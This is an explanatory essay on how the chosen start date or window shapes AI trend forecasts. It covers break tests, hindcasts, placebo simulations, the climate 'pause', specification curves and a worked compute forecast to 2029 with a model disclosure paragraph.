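The shape of a scan across start dates gives some idea of why the estimate changes. If the estimate holds steady over a long run of start dates, the choice among those dates matters little. A single jump suggests a structural break, a steady drift suggests that the trend is curved, and jagged results at the latest start dates are usually noise. A specification curve extends the scan by also varying other choices, such as the sample and the type of curve.

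A separate check is to drop one observation at a time. For the window starting in February 2024, removing any single record leaves the slope between 15.6 and 16.6 points a year. For the window starting in March 2022, removing GPT-3.5 alone raises it from 10.4 to 12.7. A trend can therefore pass this check and still depend heavily on its start date.

### The window from five years earlier

Most windows follow a rule, such as "use the last three years" or "start when the training method changed", even if the forecaster never states it. A reader can apply the same rule to the data available five years earlier and see what forecast it would have produced.

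In 2021 Lyzhov found that the training compute of the largest models had been doubling less than once every two years since 2018. Extending that trend from GPT-3 to July 2025 gives at most a sixfold rise, but Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3. Lyzhov was describing a past slowdown, not forecasting the next five years. Still, anyone who argues today that only the last three years matter should explain why the same rule would have failed so badly in 2021.

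Five years is too long a step for some AI measures. Only two of the systems in METR's time-horizon series, GPT-2 and GPT-3, existed by the end of 2021, so for a series like that a reader has to go back one or two years instead.

### Hindcasts from several dates

A forecaster can make this check systematic by repeating the hindcast from successive past dates. An expanding window keeps the same start date and grows with each step, while a rolling window keeps the same length by dropping an old observation for each new one. Rolling windows suit a forecaster who thinks data become less relevant with age.

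One hindcast is weak evidence, because a forecaster can choose a date that makes the method look good. Epoch AI avoided this problem in its test for acceleration by running hindcasts from many dates and choosing its main measure of error in advance.

A forecaster can still get a misleading result by choosing where the hindcasts begin. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, studied a common test of whether one extra variable improves a forecast, set to raise a false alarm 5% of the time. When they tried every split between the first 10% and the first 90% of the data and kept the best result, the false alarm rate rose to 15%. Trying only splits that left the last 10% to 20% of the data for testing still raised it above 10%. False alarms are most likely when the test period is short, while real improvements are easier to detect when it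 is long. Hansen and Timmermann's remedy is to let researchers search for the best split but hold the result to a stricter threshold, which may have to be 1% or lower to keep false alarms at 5%.

Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, examine the length of the window used to fit a model. They list seven exchange-rate studies with windows from just under 8 years to 26 years, and note that researchers commonly report results for only one length. A badly chosen length can hide a model's forecasting ability, and a researcher who tries many lengths and publishes the best result can make a useless model look good. Rossi and Inoue run the test for every length from 15% to 85% of the data, take either the largest result or the average, and compare it with a threshold that accounts for trying many lengths. They advise everyone to use the same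 15% limit, since researchers could otherwise search over the limits too.

Accounting for the choice of window can strengthen a finding as well as weaken it. When Rossi and Inoue applied their method to exchange rates, the evidence that economic models can beat a simple "no change" forecast became much stronger. Several models did well only with short windows, probably because the relationships behind exchange rates keep changing.

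Hindcasts also give less independent evidence than they seem to. In *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, Hansen and Timmermann (2012) proved that a common hindcast comparison between a simple model and an extended version of it equals the difference between two ordinary tests of fit, so doing well in such a hindcast is closely related to fitting the data well.

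### Testing for a break

A forecaster who starts a window at some date often claims that the trend changed then. In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow published a test for this. It compares the errors around one line fitted to all the data with the errors around two lines, one before the date and one after:

F = ((S₁ − S₂)/k) / (S₂/(n − 2k)).

S₁ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, S₂ is the sum around the two separate lines, n is the number of observations, and k is the number of constants in each line, which is two for a straight line (its level and its slope). Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the question is whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce.

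For the fourteen records on the Epoch Capabilities Index, S₁ is 216. With a break between 13 and 24 May 2024, S₂ is 17.7, which gives an F of about 56. If the forecaster had fixed that date in advance, any F above 4.1 would be significant at the 5% level.

But the date came from trying all nine places where a break would leave at least three records on each side and keeping the best. This search makes a false alarm more likely. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 40% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95^10). Tests for breaks at neighbouring dates use nearly the same data, so they are not independent, and the correct adjustment is smaller than for ten independent tests. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, calculated thresholds that allow for this overlap. The table gives these thresholds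 for k × F at the 5% level for large samples.

| Where the forecaster looked for a break | One constant can change | Two constants can change |
|---|---|---|
| One date, fixed in advance | 3.84 | 5.99 |
| The middle 50% of the data | 7.87 | 10.78 |
| The middle 70% | 8.68 | 11.72 |
| The middle 90% | 9.71 | 12.80 |

A result of 6 on a test for a change in one constant is good evidence of a break if the date was fixed in advance, but not if the forecaster found the date by searching the middle 70% of the record. The break in the Epoch Capabilities Index has an F of 56, well above the threshold even after a cautious correction for nine tries raises it from 4.1 to about 9. The test assumes that errors in neighbouring records are independent, which is doubtful when successive models share much of their design.

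Andrews's thresholds require the explanatory variables to fluctuate around stable values, as the econometrician Bruce Hansen points out in *Structural Breaks* (2012). Calendar time doesn't meet this condition because it only increases. The thresholds therefore suit a test for a change in average yearly growth, but a test for a change in a trend line fitted against time needs thresholds from simulation.

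Searching for a break also makes the later trend less certain. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research judgement of AI systems with that of human experts, tested for a break at every release that left at least three models on each side. The strongest was at 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. To estimate the uncertainty in the later doubling time, the study randomly resampled the data 1,000 times and searched for the break again in each resample. Fixing the date would have narrowed the interval to between 2.3 and 4.8 months by ignoring the chance that the break came earlier or later.

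A series can also have several breaks. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron's method finds the dates that give the smallest total error for a given number of breaks. Researchers can then test whether one more break improves the fit by more than chance would. Bruce Hansen suggests a simpler method for forecasters, who mainly need the latest break. They test the whole record, split it if they find a break, and repeat the test on the later part until they find no more.

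### Trying the method on data without a break

Simulation shows how often a method finds breaks that do not exist. A reader can generate many series with constant growth and realistic noise, apply the method to each exactly as it was originally applied, including any search, and count how many show a break.

Christiano (1988), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, checked claims that the growth trend of American output had changed after the Second World War. He fitted a model with no break to 158 quarters of data up to 1987 and used it to simulate 1,000 histories. A researcher who searched each history for the date where a break looked strongest, then applied the textbook 5% threshold, would have found a "significant" break in 98% of them. Searching only the six years from 1973 to 1978, around the first oil shock, still gave false alarms about half the time.

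| Basis for the threshold | 5% threshold for F |
|---|---|
| Textbook, for a date fixed in advance | 3.1 |
| Simulation, for a date fixed in advance near the middle | 5.5 |
| Simulation, for a date found by searching | 10.2 |

The largest F-statistic in the real data was 6.14, at the start of 1950. By the textbook calculation, chance alone would produce a value that high 0.3% of the time. Once Christiano allowed for the search for a break date, the figure was over 40%. The other break dates that economists had proposed, including 1973, also failed the test.

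A related check compares the proposed date with dates when nothing relevant happened. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) tested whether AI milestones changed the relationship between AI innovation and public reaction. It scored each month of 2022 as a possible break. Four months had milestones, such as the launch of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and the other eight served as placebos. The strongest break was in February, a placebo month, and the month of ChatGPT's launch ranked eleventh of twelve. A different measure, the total size of the shift, peaked at ChatGPT's launch, but the paper describes its search for breaks as exploratory.

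### Ten to thirty observations

Economists consider 100 observations a small sample, and most AI trends have between ten and thirty. Tests on so few observations can detect breaks that don't exist or miss real ones.

Bruce Hansen's lecture has an example of the first problem. About 50 years of quarterly data on American output seemed to contain a break that had a 0.8% probability of arising by chance. When he replaced the large-sample threshold with one simulated for those data, the probability rose to 10.6%. *Testing for Structural Breaks in Small Samples* (Antoshin, Berg and Souto, 2008) reports similar trouble with the Bai–Perron tests and recommends simulating new thresholds for each sample.

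The second problem, at least as serious, is that tests often miss real breaks. In *Testing for Structural Breaks at Unknown Time*, El-Shagi and Giesen (2010) simulated series of 100 observations, each with a break in the middle large enough to be significant if the researcher knew its date. When the date was unknown, even the best tests found the break less than 40% of the time. Failing to find a break in 15 observations is therefore very weak evidence that the trend was steady.

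Breaks near the end of a series are the hardest to find, and they matter most to forecasters. Researchers usually don't search the first and last 15% of the data for breaks, because a few observations are too few to estimate a separate trend. In a series of 14 records, that rules out about two at each end. Andrews designed a test for breaks in the latest observations. It compares their errors with those of every earlier run of the same length, but it needs many earlier runs, which short AI series lack.

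The date of a break can also be far less certain than its existence. Bruce Hansen estimated that a break in American output came at the end of 1980. One standard method gave a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982. Another, designed for smaller breaks, gave an interval from 1981 to 2011, which excludes his estimate.

With so few observations, it is better to report the size of an estimated change than only whether it passed a test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* checked its method on synthetic data and then looked for periods when progress had at least doubled in speed. It found that progress became 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, which just misses the threshold but is practically the same as doubling.

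### The warming pause counted from 1998

Climate science has a well-studied case of a disputed window. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, estimated that the warming trend from 1998 to 2012 was a third to a half of the trend from 1951 to 2012, according to IEAGHG's *Has Global Warming Slowed Over the Last Decade or Not?* (2017). People called this slower warming the "pause" or "hiatus". According to Risbey (2018), more than two hundred climate articles discussed it, and their definitions varied.

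Much of the apparent pause in global warming came from the choice of start date. A strong El Niño, a temporary warming of the tropical Pacific, made 1998 exceptionally hot, so a line that starts there begins at a peak. The same rule of using the latest 15 years would have given the opposite answer six years earlier, because warming from 1992 to 2006 was exceptionally fast. A 2016 study by Lewandowsky and colleagues found that this trend departed further from the usual rate than the trends of the pause did.

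By 2016 the disputed window had moved, and John Fyfe and colleagues claimed that the surface had warmed significantly less from 2001 to 2014 than from 1972 to 2000. Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017), in *Global temperature evolution*, examined this claim in the HadCRUT4 temperature record, which has large gaps in the fast-warming Arctic, and in NASA's GISTEMP, which fills many of them. In HadCRUT4, warming fell from 0.17°C to 0.03°C a decade.

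People had singled out 2001 to 2014 because it showed little warming, so it could not be tested like a period drawn at random. The common mistake was to do so anyway, comparing the two slopes and calling the difference significant because their uncertainty ranges did not overlap. To account for the selection, Rahmstorf and colleagues simulated 10,000 histories from 1972 to 2014 with steady warming and normal year-to-year variation, and counted how many contained any 14-year stretch with a trend at least as low.

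| Chance of a trend as low as that of 2001 to 2014, if warming never slowed | HadCRUT4 | GISTEMP |
|---|---|---|
| In one 14-year period drawn at random | under 2% | under 10% |
| In at least one 14-year period between 1972 and 2014 | 31% | 73% |

The result was even clearer for another suggested window, 2000 to 2012. For GISTEMP, 96% of the simulated histories contained a 13-year trend at least as low, so a record without one would have been surprising.

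The slope comparison had a second flaw. Its two lines did not have to meet in 2001, and it did not account for the extra freedom that a sudden jump in temperature gives the model. Chow's test does account for it, and gave a p-value of 6.35% for HadCRUT4 and 29.5% for the record kept by NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency. Neither is significant at the 5% level, even before any allowance for the search. When Rahmstorf and colleagues made the two lines meet, none of their five records reached even 80% confidence in a change in 2001.

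They then estimated the dates of any changes from the data. In all five records, the method found changes around 1910 to 1916, in the early 1940s and around 1970 to 1975, but none after 1980. The three it found show that it could detect at least large changes. The same test did not support claims that the record heat of 2014 to 2016 showed a sudden acceleration.

They say that they could have missed smaller changes, and that later data might show that warming sped up around 2014. Their baseline starts in 1972 because an earlier analysis of the same kind of data had found a break there, so their own window also came from a search. They disclosed this, and they found the 1970s break again when they repeated the analysis.

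### Good reasons for a window that fails the scan

A window scan can show that a conclusion is fragile, but not why the forecaster chose the window or whether the window is wrong. The results of a scan of DNA sequencing costs would change sharply at 2008, when labs switched to new machines, yet a forecaster would still be right to start there. A known cause can justify a window that looks suspicious in every statistical test, particularly when the series is too short for those tests to work.

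The proposed cause of a change in trend has to fit its date, though. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* compares explanations for faster AI progress with a fitted break in February or March 2024. Training on human ratings doesn't fit, because OpenAI released its first model trained that way in 2022. Reasoning models fit better, but the first one, o1-preview, came out in September 2024, and several non-reasoning models are already on the faster trend.

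The mismatch is less damaging because the date of the break is imprecise. Epoch AI puts it in April 2024 for its own index and in October 2024 for METR's time horizons, so reasoning models could have caused the second break but not the first. A forecaster who starts in 2024 because of reasoning models should start with o1-preview, which gives 13.5 points a year in the scan above instead of 16.0.

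A forecaster can also unknowingly use a date that someone else found by searching the data. Christiano notes that a researcher may honestly test only 1973 after taking the date from a colleague who had looked at all the data. Hansen and Timmermann make the same point about whole fields, where many people try different splits and the successful ones influence what others do next. Most AI forecasters have seen METR's chart bend upwards in 2024, so even one who fits a single window from that year should use the threshold for a searched date, unless the reason for choosing 2024 holds without the chart.

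## How should a forecaster report that the answer depends on the window?

A forecaster who has tried several historical windows knows how much the forecast depends on the window, but readers usually see only the headline result. Showing them the other results takes six steps.

1. Fix the question and the horizon. Growth in the largest training run and growth across all notable models are different quantities, so a gap between them says nothing about how uncertain either one is.
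2. List the admissible windows and the reason for each before fitting any of them. Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, suggest a useful test, which is whether a researcher could defend the choice to reviewers if it were the only analysis. The list should also include the windows the forecaster rejected, with reasons.
3. Show the result for every window on the list, including the unwelcome ones.
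4. State the headline as a range that reflects the scan.
5. Say which window carries the most weight, and why.
6. Name an observation that would change the weights, with a date and a number where possible.

Forecasters who stop at step 3 leave readers to choose which trend to emphasize. In January 2026 METR published doubling times for the trends since 2019, 2023 and 2024, with confidence intervals for the trend since 2023 but not for the trend since 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year* then based its headline on the trend since 2024 and linked it to a median forecast of AGI in three years, though it also predicted that the pace would slow.

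### Multiverse analysis and the specification curve

Steps 2 and 3 borrow from psychology, where researchers began asking how much results depended on arbitrary choices after many published findings had failed to replicate. In 2016, the statistician Andrew Gelman and three co-authors introduced the name "multiverse analysis" for repeating one analysis on every version of the data that reasonable choices could produce.

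They applied it to two studies that had linked women's fertility to their religious and political views, with opposite effects for single women and women in relationships. Researchers had to decide which days of the cycle counted as fertile, who counted as single, and whom to exclude. Those choices gave 120 versions of the first data set and 210 of the second. The effect on religiosity was statistically significant in only 7 of the 120 versions of the first data set.

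Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, write that multiverse analysis was originally meant for reflection and criticism. The 2016 analysis showed which results the researchers could plausibly have reported, but it was not designed to find the best estimate of the effect.

*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015; final journal version 2020) proposed a closely related method. A specification is one complete set of analytical choices. The researcher lists every reasonable specification, estimates them all, and plots the results from smallest to largest, with marks underneath showing which choices produced each one. A specification is reasonable if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and doesn't nearly duplicate another on the list.

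Their main example was a paper's claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They identified five decisions, including which storms to drop and how to measure the femininity of a name, and combined the options into 1,728 specifications. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to 12 more. Most were positive, but only 37 supported the original finding at the usual level of significance. The journal had already printed four critiques, in which critics argued for different analyses. The curve showed that the finding was fragile, but not which critic was right.

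The last step of the method tests whether the whole set of results could have arisen by chance. For the hurricanes, Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the storms, which removes any real link between a storm's name and its death toll, and re-estimated all the specifications many times. A forecaster can't shuffle the years of a trend, because that would destroy the trend. The nearest equivalent is to run the full scan on simulated series that have no break in their trend.

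### Good and bad specifications

If a scan includes many poor analyses, they can outnumber the good ones. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, point out how quickly this happens. Five decisions with two options each give 32 combinations. If one option is better in each decision, only one of the 32 (3%) makes the right choice throughout.

One demonstration used simulated data for 300 people, in whom inflammation raised depression by a known 0.20 on a standardised scale. Combining many measures, control variables and rules for outliers produced 1,216 versions of the analysis, with a median estimated effect of 0.01. A reader relying on that median would have concluded that inflammation has no effect. Some versions relied on a single weak blood marker. Others controlled for fatigue, which both inflammation and depression cause in the simulation, and this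 pushed the estimates below zero.

The main reply is that such specifications should never enter the set. Simonsohn and colleagues tell researchers to leave out analyses they consider invalid, so that the curve shows only the effect of arbitrary choices. Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend pooling options when theory or evidence gives no reason to expect different answers, and keeping only one when it is clearly better. When nobody knows which is better, they recommend analysing the options separately and calling the result exploratory. Sorting their 1,216 specifications this way left two sets of six.

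Deciding which options belong on the list gives the researcher some freedom back. Rohrer and colleagues warn that people may judge whether options are equivalent by whether they support the preferred result, and that honest researchers will still disagree. Two teams ran specification curves on the same surveys of teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. One found only a small association, while the other found a substantial negative one for girls who use social media. Short and colleagues recommend registering the list and the reasons for it in advance. Registration won't end such disputes, but it shows readers which choice the two sides disagree about.

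Choosing a precise question first removes some of the disagreement. Rohrer and colleagues cite Katrin Auspurg's reanalysis of a published multiverse analysis whose results varied widely. Once Auspurg chose one precise question, many of the models were unsuited to answering it, and those models had produced much of the variation.

Even when a list has no bad specifications, the share of them that give a result is not the probability of that result. Rohrer and colleagues describe an "illusion of probability", in which readers take the most frequent result to be the most likely. Frequency depends on how many near-copies the analyst included. For example, Epoch AI tried sixteen cutoffs for frontier models, from the top 5 by training compute to the top 20, and growth since 2010 was always between 5.15x and 5.44x a year. A specification curve would show these as sixteen results and the 4.2x trend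 since 2018 as one, though all sixteen use nearly the same data. It is better to group near-copies and give each group one weight.

### Four years of training compute

Suppose a forecaster is asked how many times larger the largest training run in July 2029 will be than Grok 4 was in July 2025. Three of the growth rates that Epoch AI estimated from data up to May 2024 are admissible.

- 3.3x a year covers frontier models from 2018 and includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. They were among the largest runs of their time, and the question is about the largest runs.
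- 4.2x a year covers the same period without them, because most of their compute went into simulating games.
- 5.3x a year covers frontier models from 2010, when the modern period began. Nobody has firmly established why growth slowed around 2018, so the earlier years may still be informative.

The list leaves out the 9.5x trend for language models, which were catching up with the frontier, and the 4.1x trend for notable models, most of which are far from the largest. It also leaves out trends for single companies. Epoch AI found that Meta's largest models grew 7.1x a year from 2015 to 2024, which would give a 2,500-fold rise in four years, but Meta started well behind the frontier.

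A four-year multiple is the yearly factor raised to the fourth power. The calculation is easier in powers of ten, where 100x is 2 and 1,000x is 3. The last column is the standard deviation of each window's forecast in these units. For the middle window, the 90% interval runs from 3.6x to 4.9x a year, a width of 0.134. A 90% interval covers about 3.29 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 0.041 a year, or 0.16 over four years.

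| Window | Growth per year (90% interval) | Four-year multiple | In powers of ten | Spread within the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2018, with AlphaGo systems | 3.3x (2.8x to 4.1x) | 119x | 2.07 | 0.20 |
| From 2018, without them | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) | 311x | 2.49 | 0.16 |
| From 2010 | 5.3x (4.9x to 5.7x) | 789x | 2.90 | 0.08 |

To combine the windows, the forecaster adds two kinds of uncertainty:

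total variance = average variance within windows + variance between windows.

With equal weights, the average variance within windows is 0.024 and the variance between them is 0.113 (a standard deviation of 0.34), for a total of 0.137 (a standard deviation of 0.37). About four fifths of the total variance comes from the choice of window, a source of uncertainty that a standard confidence interval does not include. The middle window alone gives a standard deviation of 0.16, so an interval from that window understates the uncertainty by more than half.

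The forecaster also has to say which quantity they averaged. Averaging the powers of ten gives a central estimate of 308x, averaging the yearly growth rates gives 331x, and averaging the multiples gives 406x. Averaging the powers of ten suits a quantity that grows by multiplication, because it treats being three times too high and three times too low as equal errors.

### Choosing the weights

Pesaran and Pick argue for giving equal weight to forecasts from different windows, because this needs no estimate of when a break happened or how large it was. In their simulations, averaging beat searching for a break and using only later data, unless the break was as large as the noise in a single period. Averaging over ten evenly spaced windows did about as well as averaging over every possible window. When all the windows end at the present, equal weights still favour recent data, because the newest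 observations are in every window.

Weighting the windows by their precision, as researchers often do when they pool studies, would be a mistake. The 2010 window would get 72% of the weight because it has the narrowest interval. That interval is narrow because the window has the most data, but much of that data comes from before the slowdown.

The table shows how the weights change the forecast. The 90% range excludes the lowest and highest 5% of the combined forecast, with each window's errors modeled as a bell curve on a base-10 log scale.

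| Weights on 3.3x, 4.2x and 5.3x | Central estimate | Total spread | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 100%, 0% | 311x | 0.16 | 170x to 580x |
| Equal | 308x | 0.37 | 73x to 960x |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 310x | 0.24 | 110x to 810x |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 158x | 0.32 | 58x to 790x |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 595x | 0.28 | 120x to 1,050x |

Moving most of the weight to the middle window hardly changes the central estimate but narrows the range. Moving it to one of the other two windows either halves or nearly doubles the estimate. There is a good case for the third row, because the evidence for a slowdown is strong and the AlphaGo systems were unusual. Giving the middle window all the weight would be overconfident while the cause of the slowdown and the true size of AlphaGo Zero are in doubt. If Epoch AI's newer and much lower figure for AlphaGo Zero is right, the 3.3x window loses most of its support. Moving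 that window's 10% weight to the middle window raises the bottom of the range from 110x to 170x.

These ranges are still too narrow because they leave out new shocks to the trend and any error in the starting point. If the estimate for Grok 4 could be wrong by a factor of three either way, the total spread for the size of the 2029 run, with equal weights, rises from 0.37 to 0.47. Extrapolating from any of the three windows also assumes that the past pace can continue. If runs stopped getting longer in mid-2027, and compute then grew only as fast as the chip supply, about 2.5x a year, the middle window's 311x would fall to about 110x.

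Finding an observation that would change the weights is hard. After two years, the run sizes forecast from the 3.3x and 5.3x windows differ by a factor of 2.6, which is less than the error in even the best outside estimates. A developer's own count of the operations in a run would therefore be a useful observation.

### A disclosure paragraph

Someone publishing this forecast could attach the following paragraph.

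> The largest AI training run in July 2029 will probably use about 310 times as much compute as Grok 4 did in July 2025, with a 90% range from 110 to 810 times. The forecast combines three trends that Epoch AI fitted to data ending in May 2024: 4.2x a year since 2018 excluding the AlphaGo systems (80% weight), 3.3x a year including them (10%), and 5.3x a year since 2010 (10%). The first gets the most weight because growth slowed around 2018 and the AlphaGo systems spent most of their compute on simulated games. Equal weights would give a range from 73 to 960 times. The forecast omits trends for single companies, for all notable models and for language models that were still catching up, because they don't measure growth in the largest runs overall. The range does not allow for a new break in the trend or for error in the Grok 4 estimate. If developers report that their largest runs in mid-2027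 used about 5 × 10^27 operations, the 3.3x trend should get more weight. Reports of about 1.4 × 10^28 would favour the 5.3x trend. If runs stop getting longer in 2027, the central estimate should fall to about 110 times.

### Two published forecasts

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, the source of these growth rates, also makes a forecast by recommending 4x to 5x a year as a baseline for future growth. *AI Doubling Rate*, a web page about what faster AI progress means for organisations, projects METR's time horizons to July 2030. The table compares both forecasts with the six steps.

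| Step | Epoch AI, 2024 | *AI Doubling Rate* |
|---|---|---|
| Question and horizon | Growth in training compute, in the "near future" | Length of task AI can complete, to July 2030 |
| Windows and reasons | Several, most with a reason | One doubling time of seven months |
| Scan | Eight trends with intervals, and frontier cutoffs from the top 5 to the top 20 | One path |
| Headline | 4x to 5x a year | 1,280 hours in July 2030 |
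| Weights | Prefers frontier models since 2018 without the AlphaGo systems, and explains why | All on one rate |
| What would change it | Possible bottlenecks and speed-ups, without dates or numbers | Holds only if the seven-month rate continues |

Epoch AI does well on the middle steps. For example, it explained that it started the language-model trend in June 2017 because the Transformer appeared then and it had only 21 earlier compute estimates for such models. Its headline of 4x to 5x growth a year is the weak point, because that gives 256x to 625x over four years, a range that excludes two of the three results in the worked example. Epoch AI acknowledges that the trend is sensitive to many choices, but a reader who remembers only the headline would miss most of that uncertainty.

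*AI Doubling Rate* clearly states its projection's starting point, a time horizon of about five hours in November 2025, and its condition. But the seven-month doubling time it uses is METR's figure for the whole period since 2019, and METR had warned in March 2025 that progress might have sped up. The projection reaches 10 hours in June 2026. In May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it also added a notice that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which suggests that the best systems were already ahead of the projection.

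A scan across windows would have shown how much the forecast depended on the window chosen. Over the same 56 months, METR's 131-day doubling time since 2023 gives about 41,000 hours, or 20 working years, instead of 1,280 hours. Its 89-day doubling time since 2024 gives nearly three million hours, or about 1,400 working years. With results that far apart, it would have been more honest to publish the range or end the forecast much earlier.
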